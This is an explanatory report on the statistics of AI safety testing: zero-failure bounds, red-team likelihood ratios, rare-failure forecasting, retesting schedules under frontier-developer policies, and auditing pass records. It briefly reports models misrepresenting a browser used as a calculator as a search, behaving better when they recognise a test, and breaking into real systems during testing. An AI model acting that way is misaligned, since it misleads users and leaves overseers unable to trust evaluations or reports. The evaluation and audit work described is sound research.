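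Anthropic handled this uncertainty by giving Mythos 5.1 stricter biology safeguards than CB-1 alone had required for weaker models. The stricter safeguards provide a margin of safety now that the test scores no longer do.

The card is less convincing on influence campaigns. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both are reasonable objections to a high score, but simulated targets would make a low score doubtful too, so a developer should raise that objection before running the test.

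## What a test with no failures shows

Suppose an accountant reviews the bookkeeping model's 16 wrong answers and finds no severe errors, such as a refund recorded as a payment. The developer could then announce that its model made no severe errors in 200 problems. Developers make similar announcements when a model gives no harmful answers in a safety test. The true failure rate may still be above the observed rate of zero.

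### The rule of three

If a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, its chance of getting through all of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

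Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their main warning was that seeing no events does not justify concluding that there is no risk. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) repeats this warning. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had more than 30 patients.

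After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. The 95% means that a model with a 1% failure rate would fail at least once in about 95% of such tests. The probability that the model's failure rate is below 1% also depends on what was known about the model beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

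Only trials in which the error could have occurred count toward *n*. If 20 of the bookkeeping problems involve foreign currency and none produces a currency error, the upper limit on the rate of such errors is about 14%, not the 1.5% that 200 trials would give. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies this approach to software that reads financial documents, setting a separate limit for each kind of critical error, such as a wrong amount or currency. Showing that one kind occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials takes about 2,995 error-free trials. To be 95% confident of several limits at once, the evaluator has to divide the 5% risk among them. With five kinds of error, each limit becomes about 4.6/*n*.

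A developer that requires zero failures will also reject many good models. A model with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail at least once in 300 trials about 78% of the time.

The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the rate itself. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using cautious limits in later decisions can backfire. For example, a developer might keep an old model with a known failure rate of 0.8% because a new one, with no failures in 300 trials, has an upper limit of 1%. But a model with a rate of 0.8% would pass all 300 trials only 9% of the time, so the new one is probably better. The article recommends a Bayesian analysis that starts from what is already known about the risk.

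### How much a clean result should change a reader's mind

In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should shift belief between two hypotheses. Under one, the model has a high failure rate *p*. Under the other, it has a lower and acceptable rate *rp*, where *r* is 0.5 in the main examples. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

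Λ = [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]ⁿ.

A ratio of 1 means the result favors neither rate, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate. The table applies Kaur's formulas to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. It assumes the two rates are equally likely before the test.

| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Chance of the higher rate after a clean result | Chance of the higher rate after exactly one failure |
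|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% or 0.25% | 0.27 | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 66% |
| 0.001% or 0.0005% | 0.997 | 50% | 67% |

A clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence for the lower of two failure rates if the higher rate would be expected to produce several failures. If both rates are low enough that a clean result is likely either way, the test barely distinguishes them. For example, a model that fails once in 1,000 trials would have a clean result on 520 prompts 59.4% of the time. Kaur therefore argues that safety benchmarks have some value, but that developers should state which failure rates their tests can rule out.

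The evidence from a single failure follows a different pattern. On a logarithmic scale, a clean result carries evidence of about *np*(1 − *r*), and exactly one failure carries about ln(1/*r*) − *np*(1 − *r*) in the opposite direction. The two are equal at

*p* ≈ ln(1/*r*)/[2*n*(1 − *r*)],

which is 1.33 in 1,000 for 520 prompts. Below that rate, one failure outweighs a clean result. At 1 in 10,000 it carries about 26 times as much evidence.

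Above the crossing rate, Kaur calls the clean result the stronger evidence. But at rates above about 2.7 in 1,000, a single failure also supports the safer hypothesis, because the riskier one predicts more failures. The range in which a failure counts against the model but a clean result outweighs it is therefore about 1.3 to 2.7 in 1,000.

A single failure can also show that a model is able to produce a dangerous output, a possibility that no number of clean trials can rule out. For example, testers show this if they get working instructions for a weapon from the model and can reproduce the result.

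### The rate below which larger benchmarks do not help

Kaur also turns the formula around to find how many clean trials an evaluator needs. If the likelihood ratio must be τ or lower, the number is approximately

*n* = −ln τ/[*p*(1 − *r*)].

Suppose an evaluator can run 100,000 independent trials and is comparing two failure rates, one half the other (*r* = 0.5). The evaluator requires a clean result to at least halve the odds of the higher rate (τ = 0.5). The boundary is then about 1.4 failures in 100,000 trials. If the higher rate is below that, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve its odds.

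Halving the odds is a lenient standard for a catastrophic risk. Kaur derives a stricter one from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, τ should be 0.01. An evaluator would then need 915 clean trials for a failure rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. With 100,000 trials, the boundary rises to about 9 in 100,000.

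The boundary depends much more on the budget and the standard of evidence than on *r*. Even if the alternative were a model that never fails (*r* = 0), the first boundary would only halve, to 0.7 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim to know whether any particular danger lies below the boundary, because most of the true rates haven't been measured.

### Independence, scoring and realistic prompts

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If they were, Kaur's 95% upper limit after 520 prompts with no failures would be 0.57%. But benchmarks often contain many variations on the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. With groups of 25 prompts and a within-group correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical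 model that includes the grouping directly.

Testing only one answer per prompt can also miss failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A user who asks once is unlikely to see most of these failures, but an attacker can repeat a request many times.

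The scoring rule must also stay fixed, because it defines what counts as a failure. Kaur notes that a grader that also flags borderline answers can raise the measured rate above the boundary and make it easier to study. The result then applies to the broader category. The bookkeeping developer could count every reversed sign as a severe error, however small the amount, but a low rate of reversed signs would not show how often the model makes an expensive mistake. A grader that misses failures lowers the measured rate. If it catches half the failures, a test with no recorded failures gives a limit of 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

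The assumption that the test prompts resemble real use is perhaps the hardest to meet. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the benchmark prompts differ from those of real attackers.

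A test with no failures can miss an increase in failures in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared models' results on deliberately difficult prompts with their failure rates in real ChatGPT conversations. Four successive models all scored 0.0% for extremist content on the difficult prompts, but their rates in real use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies, and the newest model had the highest rate.

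Williams and colleagues tried a more realistic test, in which a new model writes the next reply in conversations that users had with an earlier one. The predicted rates of misbehavior were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues think the main cause was a mismatch between the simulated and real environments.

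An audit of about 700,000 samples of real traffic after GPT-5.4's release found no new kind of misbehavior. This supports an upper limit of about 2.9 per 100,000 on the rate of each new kind, if there are at most ten new kinds and the audit catches any that appears at least ten times. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.4 per 100,000 for a single kind, but only if the audit could recognize that kind from one case.

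An audit of this size also shows that Kaur's ceiling of 100,000 trials is too low for some developers. With 700,000 independent trials and the same lenient standard, the boundary would fall to about 2 in a million. Even so, OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million would miss it about 90% of the time.

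### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

Evaluators can get more evidence from fewer trials by using a procedure that affects safe and unsafe models differently. Suppose a team of expert attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.11.

If the model was equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable before the test, one failed attack would reduce the chance that it is unsafe from 50% to 10%. Kaur calculates that a benchmark on which unsafe models fail 0.1% of prompts and acceptable models fail 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence.

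How strongly a failed attack suggests that a model is acceptable depends on the attackers' success rates against both unsafe and acceptable models. If they succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed attacks provide slightly less evidence than one does in the first case. If both rates are 90%, a failed attack provides no evidence. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured the rates well for real procedures.

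Developers can estimate the first rate by attacking a reference model they know has the dangerous ability. The estimate will be too high if the tested model behaves better when it recognizes a test but the reference model does not. The second rate is harder to estimate because that requires models known to be acceptable. Each complete attack should count as one trial, because when an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer, those prompts are not independent.

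### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

A test with no failures can still provide information about rare failures if the evaluator measures how close each prompt came to causing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behavior. They then use the ten highest probabilities in the sample to project how the maximum will rise as users send more prompts.

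Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations, suggests a pattern for this growth. Let *Q*(*n*) be the failure probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Then −ln *Q*(*n*) should shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, so −ln *Q*(*n*) has shrunk by one third, and the forecast shrinks it by another third for each further tenfold increase in *n*.

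| Prompts | Highest chance of failure expected for any one prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

With one answer per prompt, the test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly show no failures. The developer would still learn from the forecast that 100,000 prompts will probably include one that produces a failure about once in 60 attempts.

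Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with prompts asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

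Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same information. Because each forecast relies on only ten prompts, it can change considerably with the sample. The researchers extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and assumed that future prompts would come from the same source as the test prompts. Attackers who learn from earlier attempts would break that assumption.

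Angell and colleagues later found a way to measure the probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, though it requires access to the model's weights. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could raise the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low probability for one wording is weak evidence that the others are low too.

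Another approach is to look for the inputs on which failures concentrate. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested small models on many variants of school math problems. In one set, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's failures involved the fraction 2/7. By testing such inputs more often and correcting for the oversampling, the researchers reduced the number of trials needed by a factor of up to 156, although most reductions were less than tenfold. The method requires some observed failures, so where a model had none in a million trials, the researchers could report only an upper limit on its failure rate, 0.00053% at 99% confidence.

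## How often to repeat the tests

The bookkeeping developer's 184 passes show how build 3.1.0 performed on one day. By the next month, the developer may have retrained the model, a hosting company may have altered it, or customers may be asking different questions. The developer's cadence, or schedule of repeat tests, determines how soon it finds out if the 92% figure is no longer accurate.

### When a result lapses

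A score applies only to one version of a model tested under one protocol, so a developer that changes either one has no test result for what it now sells. How many of the tests it should repeat depends on the change.

| Change | Why the old score may not apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Training can improve some skills and damage others. | The whole benchmark |
| New prompt or reasoning setting | The same weights may give different answers. | The whole benchmark |
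| New tool, such as web access | The model can now do things it could not do in the test. | The whole benchmark, plus tests for new kinds of error |
| Stricter safeguards | The model may refuse legitimate requests. | The whole benchmark, with a separate count of refusals |
| New use, such as payroll | The benchmark has no items for it. | A new test with its own declaration |

The old score is still useful as a first guess. If build 3.2.0 differs from 3.1.0 by one small correction, its success rate is probably near 92%, but small updates sometimes break things that seem unrelated. An FDA change control plan therefore specifies the test in advance, but the manufacturer still has to run it on each update.

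A model's name is a poor guide to whether a test result is current. Google counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run, although it tests new versions further.

A developer that builds on another company's hosted model may not know when something has changed. The model name it uses may point to whichever version is newest, or the host may change the system prompt, the safeguards or the way it runs the model. The developer should use a dated version if the host offers one and record the version identifier with every result. It can also send the same 50 problems every day and compare the answers with earlier ones. If an update changes the answers to 5% of problems, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 answers will change. Answers vary a little even without an update, so the developer first has to measure how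 many change on an ordinary day. This check shows only that something changed, and finding out whether the model got worse takes a much larger test.

A result can lapse even if the model stays exactly the same. In its exploratory test, the bookkeeping model solved only 62% of payroll problems. If payroll grows from nothing to a tenth of customers' questions, the overall success rate falls from 92% to

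0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 62% = 89%.

The declared benchmark contains no payroll problems, so the developer could run it every day and still get 92%.

### Dates, events, growth and continuous sampling

Tests on fixed dates, such as the first Monday of each quarter, are easy for outsiders to check. They can also catch changes that nobody announced. But they waste effort when nothing has changed, and a bad update can stay in use for months.

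If the developer tests whenever it changes the weights, prompt, tools, safeguards or intended use, it can find a fault before customers do, but only if it knows about the change. Tying tests to changes also gives the developer a reason to call an update too minor to test, so the declaration should list the events that require a test.

A developer can schedule tests for dangerous abilities according to growth in the resources behind a model. One measure is effective compute, which is the computing used in training multiplied by improvements in the efficiency of training methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a year in which both triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a rule that requires tests after every fourfold increase would mean testing about every seven and a half months. If progress doubled in speed, the interval would shrink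 to less than four months without a change to the rule. The weakness is that a model can also gain abilities from better prompts or tools, which add nothing to the computing used in training.

The developer can also sample real work continuously. A bookkeeper might check 40 randomly chosen answers a day, with customers' permission. Of the four methods, only this one would reveal the shift toward payroll by itself. But it finds problems only after customers have encountered them, and a person has to work out the right figure for each answer. A developer can combine the methods by testing before every release, checking a hosted model daily, sampling real work, and repeating the full test by a set date even if nothing seems to have changed.

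### Current rules for the most capable models

The main rules for the most capable general-purpose models set separate schedules for testing, for reporting and for reviewing the developer's own policy. A developer that must publish a report every six months may not have to run new tests that often.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers that sign it to run lighter evaluations, such as automated benchmarks, at trigger points throughout a model's life. Developers choose the trigger points and must justify them. These might be dates, amounts of training compute, stages of development or changes in who can use the model. Before release, developers must carry out a full risk assessment.

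The developer must repeat the full assessment and update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds. Such grounds include further training, new tools, a serious incident and a major improvement in evaluation methods. A better test can undermine an earlier result even if the model has not changed, because it may find an ability that the old test missed. If the developer itself changes the model, it must finish the assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

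Measure 7.6 of the Code also sets a reporting interval. Developers must send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (such as its tools and access) have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, a suitable reference model for every identified risk.

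The update must use the results of a full assessment, so in this case the developer must do an assessment to meet the reporting date, although it can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. Separately, the developer must review its safety framework at least every 12 months.

Anthropic used to set an interval for testing and now sets one for reporting. Its first policy, from September 2023, set a three-month testing interval. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy updates page that it once finished a round of evaluations three days late, and reports that the delay let its teams improve their elicitation. Anthropic had found that the three-month interval pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. In October 2024 it changed the trigger for a comprehensive assessment to a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated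 improvements made after the main training.

Anthropic's reason for doubling the interval between tests is a good one, even though doing so after missing a deadline invites suspicion. Repeating a test more often does not make up for weak elicitation. However, a new ability may go unnoticed for longer when tests are less frequent.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and introduced Risk Reports, which assess the risks of all its public models together. Under version 3.4, in force since July 8, the policy no longer sets a testing interval, but Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must include evaluation results and covers the models as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed in public, it must publish a separate analysis.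 If it finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to do so.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties testing to events. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, for example when customers are allowed to train them further. It runs automated tests on each covered model before deployment, and its safety advisers can ask for slower work such as expert red teaming. Smaller updates come under the framework if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI would need some kind of test to notice such an increase, so this rule works only if OpenAI also runs a quick check on minor updates.

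In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal compliance while keeping the first as its foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework commits OpenAI to decide every six months whether to update the Model Reports on its most capable models, and to review the framework itself at least every 12 months. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The EU Code's exception is narrower because it also requires that the model's tendencies and affordances have not changed. A model that gained access to customers' bank accounts but no new skills might qualify for OpenAI's exception but not the Code's.

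Google fully assesses a new frontier model for dangerous abilities before first releasing it. After each round of further training, it usually checks the new version's performance on general benchmarks and other characteristics. It repeats the full assessment if the version is meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine Google's reasons for considering it safe. Google reviews its framework at least once a year but sets no fixed dates for testing models.

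Google's alert thresholds have to allow for the time between full assessments. Suppose scores on a chemistry test rise by three points a month and the next full assessment is six months away. The alert threshold must then be at least 18 points below the critical score, or a model could cross both between assessments. Google may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, ties public reporting to releases. Developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The report summarizes the developer's risk assessments, and the developer must update its safety framework at least once a year, according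 to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Developers also submit rolling summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

| Policy | Testing | Regular reporting | Review of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Lighter tests at trigger points; full assessment before release and when its conclusions no longer hold | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Every 12 months |
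| Anthropic | No fixed interval | Every three to six months | Outside review of compliance about once a year |
| OpenAI | Before covered deployments; lighter tests at trigger points | Decision every six months on whether to update | Every 12 months |
| Google | Before the first release; checks after further training | No fixed interval | Every year |

### How long a change goes unnoticed

If tests are a time *T* apart and a change is equally likely to happen at any moment, the next test comes *T*/2 later on average. With quarterly tests, that is about six and a half weeks. The calculation assumes that the next test is certain to detect the change. If each test has an independent probability *q* of detecting it, the average delay becomes

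*T*(1/*q* − 1/2).

The average time to detection is three quarters of the interval between tests if each test has an 80% chance of detection, and one and a half intervals if the chance is 50%.

The size of the test therefore matters as much as its frequency. Suppose the developer wants to detect a fall from 92% to 89% by comparing two runs on separate sets of problems. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each run needs

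*n* = 7.85 × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.89 × 0.11)/0.03² ≈ 1,500 items.

With only 200 items in each run, the chance of detecting the fall is about 17%. If the chance were the same at every quarterly test, the fall would go unnoticed for more than five quarters on average. Using the same items in both runs, as in the paired comparison of two builds, can reduce the number needed from 1,500 to a few hundred.

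The best interval also depends on costs. Suppose a full test costs *C*, harmful changes occur at a rate of λ per week, and each one costs customers *h* for every week it goes unnoticed. If every test detects any such change, the average weekly cost is *C*/*T* + λ*hT*/2, which is lowest at

*T* = √(2*C*/(λ*h*)).

If a test costs $2,000 and harmful changes happen twice a year, each costing $500 a week, the best interval between tests is about 14 weeks. If each change cost $50,000 a week, the best interval would be about ten days. The developer will know the price of a test far better than the frequency or cost of harmful changes, but a rough guess is often enough. Because the interval varies inversely with the square root of the estimated harm, a fourfold error in that estimate only doubles or halves the interval.

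### False alarms and accumulated evidence

Testing more often also produces more false alarms. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the developer runs it every week, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%,

assuming the tests are independent. A monthly test would give 46%. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may stop taking them seriously.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the 52 tests, so that each one has a risk of about 0.1%. But the developer would then need about 3,300 items per test, instead of 1,500, to keep an 80% chance of detecting the fall to 89%. This method wastes information because the developer judges each week separately and ignores several slightly poor results in a row.

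Sequential tests add up the evidence as it arrives. The classic version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two possible rates. After each answer, the developer updates a running total:

- A wrong answer adds ln(0.11/0.08) ≈ 0.318, because wrong answers are more likely if the rate has fallen to 89%.
- A right answer adds ln(0.89/0.92) ≈ −0.033.
- If the total reaches 2.77, the developer stops and concludes that the rate has fallen.
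- If it drops to −1.56, the developer stops and concludes that it hasn't.

These limits give a false alarm risk of about 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 270 problems on average if the rate is still 92%, and about 345 if it has fallen to 89%. A test of fixed length with the same two risks would need about 560. That is fewer than 1,500 because it treats the original 92% as known and looks only for a fall. If a developer instead runs an ordinary test and checks for significance every 50 items, each check adds to the risk of a false alarm.

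Wald's test ends with a decision, but a developer that monitors a product needs a rule it can keep applying. Factories use control charts for this. With the simplest kind, the developer plots the number of wrong answers each week and raises an alarm if one week's number is far above normal. With a cumulative sum chart, it adds up the excess from several weeks.

Suppose the bookkeeping developer tests 200 new problems every week. It expects 16 wrong answers at a success rate of 92% and 22 at 89%, so it allows the midpoint, 19. Each week it adds the number of wrong answers minus 19 to a running total, resets the total to zero if it falls below zero, and raises an alarm if it reaches 12.

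| Week | Wrong answers | Difference from 19 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 23 | +4 | 4 |
| 4 | 21 | +2 | 6 |
| 5 | 24 | +5 | 11 |
| 6 | 22 | +3 | 14 (alarm) |

No single week here looks disastrous. The next table compares this rule with two that look at one week at a time.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Weekly tests needed, on average, to notice a fall to 89% |
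|---|---|---|
| 23 or more wrong in one week (about the 5% level) | 20 weeks | 2 |
| 28 or more wrong in one week | About 7 years | 9 |
| Running total of 12 or more | About 7 years | 4 to 5 |

The cumulative chart has about as few false alarms as the stricter weekly rule and detects the fall in half the time. But if a broken tool makes the model fail 60 problems in one week, either chart will show it at once, so a developer mainly worried about sudden failures gains little from the more complicated cumulative chart.

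These figures assume a starting rate of exactly 92%, but the original test's confidence interval runs from about 87% to 95%, so the developer would need several weeks of results to set the limits properly. It would also need more than 10,000 new problems a year, or a steady sample of real work. If it reuses the same 200 problems, an unchanged model's score will vary less from week to week, so the limits should be tighter and based on repeated runs.

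After an alarm, the developer should first check whether the scorer, the answer key or the host's settings changed, then repeat the test on different problems. It should decide in advance what it will do if the model's performance has really fallen, because withdrawing a product is harder once customers depend on it.

### How repeated use wears out a test

A developer can run the same 200 problems hundreds of times without making the test less reliable, as long as it doesn't use the results to change the model. Suppose the developer's staff study the 16 failures and correct four of them in each new build, without improving the model in any other way. The next three builds score 188, 192 and 196, but their success rate on new problems stays at 92%. Staff can also inflate the score without reading any of the test problems, by trying several builds and keeping the one with the highest score.

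Testing a hosted model also means sending the test items to another company, which may store them and use them in training unless the contract forbids it.

One remedy is to rotate the problems. The developer could write 1,000 problems and draw 200 at random for each test, so that each problem appears in about one test in five. But different draws vary in difficulty, which would make it harder to tell a real change from luck. The difference between two scores of 92% on separate draws has a standard error of 2.7 points.

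The developer could instead use 100 fixed problems and 100 new ones in each test. The fixed problems allow a direct comparison with earlier builds, and the new ones show whether repeated use has made the fixed ones less reliable as a test. If a build solves 97 of the fixed problems and 89 of the new ones, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that the fixed problems have become less reliable. The gap may also arise because the new problems happen to be harder, so the developer should run an old build on them too.

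Another remedy is to reserve a set of items for release decisions. Someone outside the development team keeps the items, runs the test and tells the team only whether the model passed. Even that result reveals a little information, and a team that can keep submitting builds will eventually pass by chance, so the declaration should limit the number of attempts. After a release, the developer can move the used items into its practice set and write new ones for the next release. Two releases a year with 200 items each would require 400 new items a year. Replacing a saturated benchmark also brings in new items, but repeated use can make a test unreliable long before models reach its maximum score.

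### Studies of outdated models

Published research rarely comes with a schedule for repeat tests, and readers often apply its findings to newer models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in such studies trail the best available. They identified 18,574 papers, dated January 2022 to April 2026, that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. They then compared the strongest model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability on which GPT-5 scores 150.

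The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The papers were therefore behind before publication delays began, and the gap grew by about four points a year.

The size of the gap is uncertain, and the reported 10.45 points may be too high. Only 18.4% of the papers with available full texts gave the date of the tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the other dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. This gap may be smaller because researchers who report dates choose newer models, or because the estimated dates make other papers look more outdated than they were. Either way, the typical study tested a model below the frontier. The data may also contain errors because a language model extracted them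 from the papers, and Gringras and Salahshoor checked its work mainly against other language models.

An old result can still be correct for the model that produced it. Readers make a mistake when they apply it to AI in general, and an estimated 52.5% of abstracts encouraged this by drawing conclusions about AI as a category. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with newer models, so they don't know how many conclusions would change. They also don't know why researchers chose the models they did, though cost, limited access and slow publication are possible reasons.

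The proposed 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, includes the exact model version, the test date, the reasoning setting and the tools. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether it was on. The bookkeeping developer could fit most of this in one line beside the score: build 3.1.0, the run date, medium reasoning effort, a calculator and no web access.

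## How an auditor checks and reports a pass record

The bookkeeping developer's customers have only its word that its model solved 184 of 200 problems. An auditor can compare the announcement with the declaration and the logs, then tell customers how much of the announcement the evidence supports.

### From the declaration to the count

The auditor first gets the declaration and confirms its date from the registry's timestamp or the published hash. The auditor then looks for earlier runs. The developer's test log may leave them out, but the usage records or bills for the computers that ran the model should show them. If the records show 200 requests in February and the declaration dates from March, the developer has to explain those requests. If they show no requests before the declaration, an earlier run is less likely, but the developer could have used a machine that the auditor doesn't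 know about.

Next, the auditor compares the declared tests with the results, looking for declared tests that have no result and for results from tests that the developer added later. Similar names can refer to different tests. Reuel and colleagues, for example, trace a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" to a smaller set, MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. A developer that had declared the full MATH benchmark could not use that score.

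Model names can also be inconsistent, since one source may write "gpt-4" where another writes "gpt-4-0613". If the developer has its own weights, the auditor can compare the hash of the tested file with that of the build customers receive. For a hosted model, the auditor has to rely on the version identifier in the logs.

The auditor then rebuilds the denominator from the raw log. Each of the 200 problems should have exactly one final outcome. Suppose the log contains 207 trials. Four of the seven extra trials were retries after a server error with no output, and the declaration allows such retries. The other three were retries after the model exceeded the two-minute limit, and it got all three right the second time. The declaration sets the limit but has no rule for trials that exceed it. The developer treated these cases as server errors. The auditor would count them as failures, because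 allowing retries after a timeout would largely defeat the purpose of the limit.

The stricter count gives 181 passes instead of 184. The model passes under either count, so the auditor can report both without choosing between them. With five such retries, the stricter count would have been 179, and the verdict would have depended on how to count retries, which the declaration doesn't specify.

### Checking the passes

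An auditor needs a complete list of transcripts before sampling any of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real computer systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which no random sample of the original 141,000 could have revealed. Anthropic discovered the missing set only while assembling material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

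The closer the score is to the pass mark, the more passes the auditor should read. If it reads 30 of the 184 passes, chosen at random, and all are genuine, it still can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that 16 of the 184 are false. Five false passes would be enough to change the overall result to a fail. To rule out five or more, the auditor would have to read 83 transcripts without finding a false pass. On the stricter count of 181 passes, two false ones would change the result, and the auditor would have to read 141 transcripts to rule that out, so it may as well read them all. It should also read some of the failures, in case the answer key or the grader was wrong.

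The auditor then reruns a random sample of problems under the declared protocol. Suppose it reruns 50 and the outcome changes on four, with three recorded passes now failing and one recorded failure now passing. If the record was reported honestly, changes in both directions are equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 63% of the time. If instead nine recorded passes now failed and no recorded failures now passed, a split that uneven would occur by luck only 0.4% of the time.

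The sample an auditor reruns has to include recorded failures as well as passes. If the model has a 92% chance of passing each problem, an auditor who reran 50 recorded passes would see four of them fail on average, even though nothing was wrong with the record.

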